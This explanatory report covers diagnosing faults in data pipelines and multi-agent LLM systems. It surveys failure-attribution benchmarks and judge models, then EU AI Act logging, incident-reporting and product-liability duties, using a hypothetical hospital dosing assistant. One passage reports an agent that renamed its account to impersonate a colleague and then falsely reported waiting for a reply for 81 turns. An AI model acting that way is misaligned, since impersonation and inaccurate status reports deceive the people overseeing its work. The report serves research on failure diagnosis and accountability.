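This approach generally gave the smallest errors across four groups of real datasets with simulated faults. In one 12-week test, an update changed the units of payment amounts alongside other faults. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing the units as the most valuable repair, while a version that ignored changes in the customers estimated that this repair would do slight harm. The full method still missed a sharp fall in week 8, when cancellations nearly doubled. Most of the experiments also assumed that someone had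 already identified the pipeline faults, which is often the hardest part of an investigation.

### Telling a pipeline fault from real change

Standard drift alarms are little help here because they go off too often. When Shankar and Parameswaran compared taxi data from January 2020 with later weeks, drift tests were significant from February onwards, but the model's accuracy did not start to fall until late March. Large shifts can also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found large changes in the images from two outside sites, but a substantial fall in performance at only one.

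The pattern of a shift is more informative. Shankar and Parameswaran give the example of a new maps service that returns kilometres instead of miles. A sudden rise in all the distances would be abnormal, even though a few odd values are expected. For the hospital, a units error should start at a particular time, affect particular clinics, and multiply weights by about 2.2. Heights and ages come from other columns, so they should stay the same. If the hospital were really treating larger patients, heights would probably change too. Earlier weights for the same patients are even better evidence, because a patient's weight can't go from 70 kg to 154 kg in a week.

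Sometimes the records aren't enough to identify the cause. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing a shift back through the pipeline and then checking whether a known outside event explains it. If neither step finds a source, the procedure ends with "cannot determine", because the cause could be an undetected fault or an unrecorded change in the world. A hospital that gets this result can still weigh a sample of its patients again.

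## Finding the failing step in an AI agent's log

Replay, replacement and statistical tests all require extra runs. Reading the log of the failed run to find the step that went wrong would avoid them. This is hard with AI agents, because a run can have more than a hundred steps and several mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 841 errors in TRAIL, a set of 148 human-annotated agent logs, or an average of about 5.7 per log.

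### Why agents' logs are hard to read

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing crashed, but the agent wrongly believed that Alex had received the question, and it recorded that belief in ordinary sentences. Software can check that such sentences are stored intact, but it can't check whether they are true.

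A mistake often occurs long before its symptom appears. Wang, Wen and colleagues used the language model Claude to label 95 failed runs. In the median run, the fault entered after 18% of the steps, and the symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists invented facts, misrouted messages and wrong tool calls among the errors that can spread until their origin is hidden.

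Agents also repair many of their own mistakes, so *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) does not count an error as a cause of the failure if a later step brings the run back to a valid state.

### Which mistake is decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and selects the earliest if a run has several. The TraceElephant benchmark uses a different rule, which blames a checking component for missing a mistake it was supposed to catch.

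Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing assistant with a team of agents, and the patient again weighs 70 kg:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | Opens the record of another patient with the same surname |
| 2 | Records | Notices the wrong date of birth and opens the right record, which reads "154, lb" |
| 3 | Records | Reports a weight of 154 kg |
| 4 | Dosing | Calculates 154 × 1.5 = 231 mg |
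| 5 | Checking | Approves the dose, although its task is to compare the units with the record |
| 6 | Ordering | Sends the order for 231 mg |

Step 1 is the first mistake, but correcting it would only save a step, because the records agent would still misreport the weight. Correcting step 3 would prevent the wrong order, because the dose would then be 105 mg. Correcting step 5 would also prevent it, because the checking agent would send the dose back. Steps 3 and 5 are therefore both decisive errors. The failing step is step 3 under the "earliest" rule and step 5 under the TraceElephant rule, so a method that answers "step 3" would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

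The answer also depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 1 would also repair step 3, so even a harmless mistake at step 1 would be decisive. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, avoid this by defining the outcome as what the same agents would do after the correction.

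Both definitions still treat the outcome as fixed, although the same agents may act differently each time. If the records agent drops the unit in only 90% of runs, one rerun from a corrected step 1 could succeed by chance and make that step look decisive.

It can even be unclear what counts as a mistake. Xia and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked how much money collecting bottles would bring in, based on Wikipedia. One agent failed to find the price of a bottle in steps 2 to 5, and another used an assumed price in step 6. They call step 6 the decisive error. But finding the price in step 2 would presumably also have prevented the failure, so they are right only if a failed search doesn't count as a mistake.

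### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can find the responsible agent and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that often require web research. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one per question, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

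Three experts annotated the logs, which took 84 hours. Their guideline was to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps. This differs from the formal definition, which is based on when the mistakes occurred. In the dosing run, an annotator who thought approving the dose was worse than misreading the unit would choose step 5. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. The labels are expert judgments about what a correction would have done, not results of reruns.

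Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model to read a log:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log up to each new step, judges whether that step contains an error, and stops at the first one it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

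The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over four tests, which used the two types of log with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helps the model compare the agents, but it then picks the right step less often than chance. When the model reads the log one step at a time, it finds the right step only slightly more often than chance. In the dosing run, it would also probably stop at step 1, because it would not yet have read step 2, which repairs the mistake.

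Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and on the longest logs all three methods identified the failing step close to 0% of the time. They came close more often. On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most Magentic-One failures. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual attributions are wrong.

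### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer methods find the right step far more often on the same benchmark, but their test conditions differ:

| Method | Language model | What it received | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLocate | Qwen-7B, trained on half of the logs | Question and log | 38.1% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | Best of six models for each type of log | Question, log and correct answer | 53.2% | 24.1% |
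| EMFA | GPT-4o | Question and log | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | Qwen3.5-plus | Question and selected steps | 58.7% | 31.0% |

In AgentLocate, a method by Xia and colleagues, a language model first acts as a judge and identifies an agent and a step as the source of the failure. Three evaluators, which use the same model with different prompts, then reread the log and each give an answer with a confidence score. The answer with the highest total confidence wins. The judge then trains on this feedback and gives the final verdict on new logs.

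On the generated systems, AgentLocate's best accuracy in identifying the responsible agent was 69.05%, and its accuracy in identifying the failing step was 38.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 42 logs. If so, 38.1% is 16 logs, and the true rate could be from about 25% to 53%. On Magentic-One, reading the log step by step instead of all at once raised step accuracy from 16.7% to 37.5%, or five more logs out of 24.

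Several other methods draw a graph of which steps depend on which. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model links two steps if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method picks a suspect step from this graph, then moves along the links while a model simulates how correcting more of the steps would change the final answer. If no single correction is enough, the method picks the step whose correction helps most.

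This happened in a run about a programming puzzle. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third invented a solution at step 12. DCFA chose step 12, which matched the human label.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that looks for errors that spread and for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. EMFA collects up to four candidates and uses a model to predict which repair would have made the run succeed, but doesn't carry out the repair. When the search for loops was removed, EMFA's step accuracy on the generated systems fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

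Researchers studying cascading failures, in which one error sets off others, have tried to shorten the log before a judge reads it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is. It passes the most unusual 20% of steps and their immediate neighbours to a judge, such as the existing method CORRECT. On the full Who&When benchmark, DuoTrace with CORRECT found the right agent in 72.3% of logs and the right step in 50.0%. The filter can miss a mistake that looks normal, as a weight of 154 kg might well do.

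The table's three best figures for Magentic-One correspond to 19, 18 and 14 logs out of 58, so the ranking could easily change with other logs. FAMAS found the right action in 41% of these failures, but it needs the correct answer and 20 reruns.

Long logs are still difficult. *DeFA* (2026), another method that follows dependencies, found the right step in 52.7% of Who&When logs overall but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Results on one benchmark also don't predict results on another. DeFA reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, while DuoTrace with CORRECT reached 30.1% on AgentErrorBench and 22.9% on logs from LongRCA. Because the logs and labels differ, these numbers don't show whether methods have improved or worsened.

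None of these figures come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a newer model doesn't guarantee an improvement. EMFA was more accurate with GPT-4o than with three newer open models, which scored between 39.7% and 40.5% on the generated systems.

### From the step to the kind of fault

A method can correctly identify step 3 of the dosing run as the failing step without showing what kind of fault occurred. If the records agent received "154, lb" and misread it, this may be a model fault. If it received only "154", either the feed had a data fault or the harness had an integration fault and might have cut off the unit to save space. A log of what the agents wrote can't show which of these happened. *DAAF* (2026), which tries to trace a failing step to the part of the system that needs editing, notes that Who&When does not expose those parts.

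Who&When's labels also cannot record a fault in the harness, because each label has to name an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all the logs and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended after a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of the labels for these runs name an agent other than the orchestrator. An earlier mistake may already have doomed some of the runs, but a developer who improved only the named agent would not fix the crash.

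### Taxonomies of agent failure

The MAST taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025) is widely used to classify failures in multi-agent systems. *Dittany* (2026) summarises it as covering three areas: specification and system design, alignment between agents, and task verification and termination. MAST's labels include "task derailment" and "incorrect verification".

These labels describe what went wrong, not where the fault was. "Incorrect verification" fits step 5 of the dosing run if the checking agent overlooked the unit, which would be a candidate for a model fault. It fits equally well if the harness never gave that agent the patient's record, which is an integration fault.

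The labels of Wang, Wen and colleagues come closer, because they record which part of the system's state a fault first affected. In 71 of the 95 runs, this was the agents' goals, plans or knowledge. Another 11 faults began in coordination between agents, 10 in interfaces to tools, two in the outside environment and one in the model's own computation. Most of these faults probably arose in the agents' decisions, but the first group could also include context that the harness lost. A single language model assigned the labels.

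In other datasets, the origin of each fault is known because researchers planted it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* keeps the model and the task fixed and introduces faults in the surrounding system, for example by corrupting an output, sending a call to the wrong tool or overflowing the context. *TRACE* (2026) contains 60 runs in which each planted fault has a known place in the agent's context. In one run, an outdated instruction file covers invoices under $50,000 when the limit should be $25,000, so the agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. That counts as a data fault in this report if somebody was supposed to keep the file current.

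*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) assigns responsibility for a failure through a fixed sequence of checks. If the test environment broke down, the harness is responsible and the result doesn't count. If the customer-support agent lacked a rule it needed, the builder that assembled it is responsible. The failure can count against the agent only if every rule was present, for instance when the agent never asked the customer for a decisive detail. Anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same answer. But if a rule was missing and the agent also forgot to ask, the procedure holds only the builder responsible.

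A hospital could write similar rules for its own pipeline, starting with one that checks whether the source row matches the prompt. It would need to test them on the combination of model and harness it actually uses, because *When Agents Fail* (2026) found across six benchmarks that the ranking of harnesses depends on the model and the task.

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. In *VERSE* (2026), only 35.7% of planted faults turned a successful run into a failure. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits did so 44% to 50% of the time, but faults in the context did so only 6.7% of the time. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark keeps only the faults that caused a failure. A benchmark built this way could easily contain few cases of lost context, even if harnesses often lose context.

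### One language model judging another

A judge can get a high score without understanding the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on Who&When Pro with a word-counting classifier that processes each step separately, so it can't detect contradictions between steps. On the two systems whose logs include the agent's reasoning, it still found the planted error in 100% and 95% of runs. GPT-4.1, given whole logs, found it in 59% of runs on the first system.

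In that system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Small models trained as judges on its labels learned to rely on this cue and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these labels, fell by at most 9 points. A trained judge that scores well on the system's runs could therefore fail on a hospital's real logs, which lack this cue.

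The mix of planted and natural failures can also decide which method looks better. On the AFTraj benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 found far more of the natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). The tie is misleading for an investigator, who deals with natural failures.

Judges that do follow the run also tend to blame the step where a mistake becomes visible. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often named a later verification or submission step instead of the one where the error began. Xia and colleagues likewise found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run. In the dosing run, such a judge would name step 5. That is correct under TraceElephant's rule, but the judge may have chosen it only because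 the checking agent's approval comes just before the order.

A judge model may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it judges, and adding more copies of the judge doesn't necessarily help. AgentLocate's accuracy did not consistently improve when Xia and colleagues used five or seven evaluators instead of three.

An investigator should treat a judge's verdict as a hypothesis and test it by correcting the suspected step and replaying the rest of the run. The judge's confidence can help the investigator decide which verdicts to test first. In *VERSE*, which used planted faults, diagnoses with a confidence above 0.85 were right 95% of the time but made up only 45% of all diagnoses.

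## Who holds the logs and what the law requires

Testing a suspected cause requires records of the failed run, and often no single organization has them all. Suppose the hospital built the dosing assistant, rents the language model from a model company, and gets the weight feed from a records vendor. The hospital can log the source rows as they arrive, the prompts, the model's answers and the orders. The model company knows which build of the model answered, which server ran it and which other requests were in the same batch. The vendor knows what its database contained and how it produced each row.

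### What each party can prove alone

Assuming that each party kept its own records, this is what it could show on each of the three routes to 231 mg:

| | Data route | Integration route | Model route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Can show that the row was wrong by weighing the patient | Can prove the fault from the row and the prompt | Can show a wrong answer to a correct prompt, but not which build gave it |
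| Records vendor | Can find where pounds entered its data | Can clear its feed with the row "154, lb" | Can clear its feed with the row "70" |
| Model company | Can clear its model with the prompt | Can clear its model with the prompt | Can check the build, the server and the settings |

The hospital can identify an integration fault from its own row and prompt, without help. For a data fault, it can show that the feed was wrong, but only the vendor can find out whether a clinic entered the value in pounds or the vendor's software skipped a conversion.

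A model fault is the hardest for the hospital to establish. The hospital can send the model many correct prompts and count the wrong doses, but if the model company has replaced the build since the failure, it will be testing a different model. The hospital also can't rule out that the company sent the original request to a misconfigured server, which would be an integration fault on the company's side.

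The model company can clear its model on the first two routes, but it can't tell them apart, because the prompts are identical.

In the Claude Code case too, users had their own session files, but ruling out the lowered effort setting for one user required Anthropic's records.

### What the model company keeps

A customer of a hosted model usually gets the answer, the model's name, a request identifier and token counts. The name may cover several builds, and the customer generally can't see which server processed the request or which batch it was in.

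How long the company keeps prompts and answers depends on the service and the contract. If it deletes them after 30 days and a pharmacist discovers the overdose in the sixth week, only the hospital's copy is left. Under a zero-retention contract, the company doesn't store them after responding, apart from any exceptions in the contract. That protects patients' privacy, but the company then can't confirm or dispute the hospital's version of the prompt.

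A hospital can reduce this problem by setting separate retention periods for content and operating records in the contract. The build number, server, settings and time of a request contain no patient data, so the company could keep them for years even if it deletes the prompt immediately.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The provider is whoever develops such a system and puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. The hospital would be both. The model company would be a supplier, even though engineers usually call it the provider.

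| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start in 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and in 2028 for products that already have their own safety laws. A dosing assistant would probably be a medical device, so the duties would apply to it from 2028 if an outside body has to assess it.

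A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal protection, which could relax Articles 12 and 19 for devices.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the logging rule, requires logs that make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. The equivalent for the dosing assistant would be the weight row and the prompt, but Article 12 names neither. It does require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that a system proposing drug doses must log both. The general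 wording is useful because it won't go out of date as pipelines change.

According to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the same condition for deployers. If the model is hosted, the hospital therefore has no duty to keep the model company's routing records. The model company is only a supplier, so it has no duty under these articles to keep them either.

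Article 25 could fill this gap. It requires the provider and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The hospital could use the agreement to secure build numbers and routing records, but the article doesn't list what the agreement must contain.

### Reporting a serious incident

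A serious incident occurs when an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The assistant would therefore still be linked to the harm even if a pharmacist approved the wrong dose. According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or two days for some incidents.

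This link is between the system and the harm, so the hospital can report an overdose before it knows whether the feed, the join or the model was at fault. That is sensible because tracing a fault can take weeks, as it did when Anthropic investigated the decline of Claude Code.

The provider then has to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An investigator who wants to swap components before that notification should do so on a copy.

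Article 73 has had little practical effect so far because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Medical devices also have their own reporting system, and activeMind.legal's *Article 73* shows that the AI Act requires reports for these devices only when laws that protect fundamental rights are breached. The hospital would report a physical overdose under medical-device law instead.

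The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 and published a draft that September. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early-warning system for harmful patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. The warnings are more useful if reports identify the kind of fault, since ten overdoses caused by one model need a different response from ten with separate causes.

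Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* notes that companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the draft does not address. The hospital and the model company could therefore report the same overdose to different authorities, each with only part of the evidence.

### The draft standard for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage but was not yet finished.

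A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment at that time. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), requires anyone who follows it to also follow parts of ISO/IEC 24970. Once the European standard is complete and officially recognised, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the requirements it covers.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, including error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, times and component identifiers. Such records would have helped with Cloudflare's bot scores of zero, but they would help less with the order for 231 mg, which causes no error or retry. The draft sets no fixed format, so the hospital, the vendor and the model company could all follow it and still have logs that are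 hard to match.

### Liability for a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, and it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to function. A hosted model would fit that description.

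Suppose the patient who received 231 mg starts to bleed and sues. She has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
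- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The patient's chart shows a weight of 70 kg and a dose 2.2 times too high, so she may never need to know which part of the pipeline failed. A hospital that develops software for its own use can count as the manufacturer, and manufacturers are liable for defective components they choose to integrate.

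The kind of fault matters more when the companies divide the compensation between them. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and the patient can claim the full amount from either company. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design. On the integration route, the model company could use the prompt, which contains "154 kg", to support this defence. On the model route, the defence would fail unless the hospital's template contained something like the stray instruction to convert to pounds.

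The legal test also differs from the engineering one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The hospital's contract with the model company may count one wrong dose in 1,000 as an expected error, but the patient never agreed to that rate, and a contract can't limit what the companies owe her. A court could find the assistant defective even though the model met its specification.

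### Where the duties fall short

The fields that an investigator needs, such as the source row before the join and the exact model version, match these duties only in part:

| What an investigator needs | Closest duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source row and rendered prompt | Article 12 | Names neither |
| Model build, routing and settings | Written agreement under Article 25 | No list of required contents |
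| Whether each step ran | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Not final |
| Records that last until a lawsuit | Six months under Articles 19 and 26 | Patients have three years to sue |
| Matching records from each company | None | No shared request identifier |

The difference in time limits is probably the most serious gap. The three-year period starts only when the patient knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and she can sue up to ten years after the product entered service. A hospital could delete its logs after six months and still comply with the AI Act, but it would have no logs to show a court two years later. At the earlier estimate of 73 GB a year, ten years of full records would total only 730 GB, so privacy is a better reason than cost for deleting them.

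Disclosure can't recover deleted records either, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive does not specify whether a court should treat routine deletion as a failure to disclose. A company that deletes its logs still takes a risk, since it may need them to rebut a presumption or recover money from a supplier.

Even records that exist can be hard to find. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't show that those policies cover particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

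### Access for outside investigators

In most of the incidents described earlier, the company that ran the pipeline also investigated the failure and decided what to publish. That is a reason to give outsiders more access, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend for serious incidents. When a hospital and a model company each suspect the other of causing a failure, they also need someone who can read both sets of logs.

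The privacy objection is strong because one patient's records are rarely enough to estimate an error rate, which requires many other patients' requests, including successful ones. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep their system prompts and traffic routing secret. Attackers can use detailed logs to learn how to get around safety checks, and a central store of these logs would be an attractive target.

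Sealed records would meet part of the privacy objection. For each request, the model company could compute a hash of the prompt, the answer and a long random number, add the build number and settings, and sign the result. The hospital would keep the text and the random number, and both would keep the signed receipt. If they disagreed about whether the prompt contained 70 or 154, anyone could recompute the hash from the hospital's copy and compare it with the receipt. The random number would stop anyone who had only the receipt from guessing the weight. This would work even under a zero-retention contract.

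A receipt proves which text the companies exchanged, but the model company could still sign a false build number. To check it, a trusted outside expert could run the disputed prompt on the stored build at the company's premises and report only how often the answer is 231 mg, so the company wouldn't have to hand over a copy of the model. The company would have to keep old builds, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up only about 2 TB in a 16-bit format. Keeping the old serving software and hardware available would be harder, and without them the failure rate might differ.

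Courts already use similar compromises for trade secrets. Mondaq's *Defective by design* lists restricted access to documents, limits on who may attend hearings, and redaction. Any redaction here would have to leave the weights and units readable.

Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order companies to retain data and give access to their systems, and it can appoint independent experts. These powers mainly cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude medical devices, so for the dosing assistant the hospital would have to rely on national authorities, a court or its contract with the model company.
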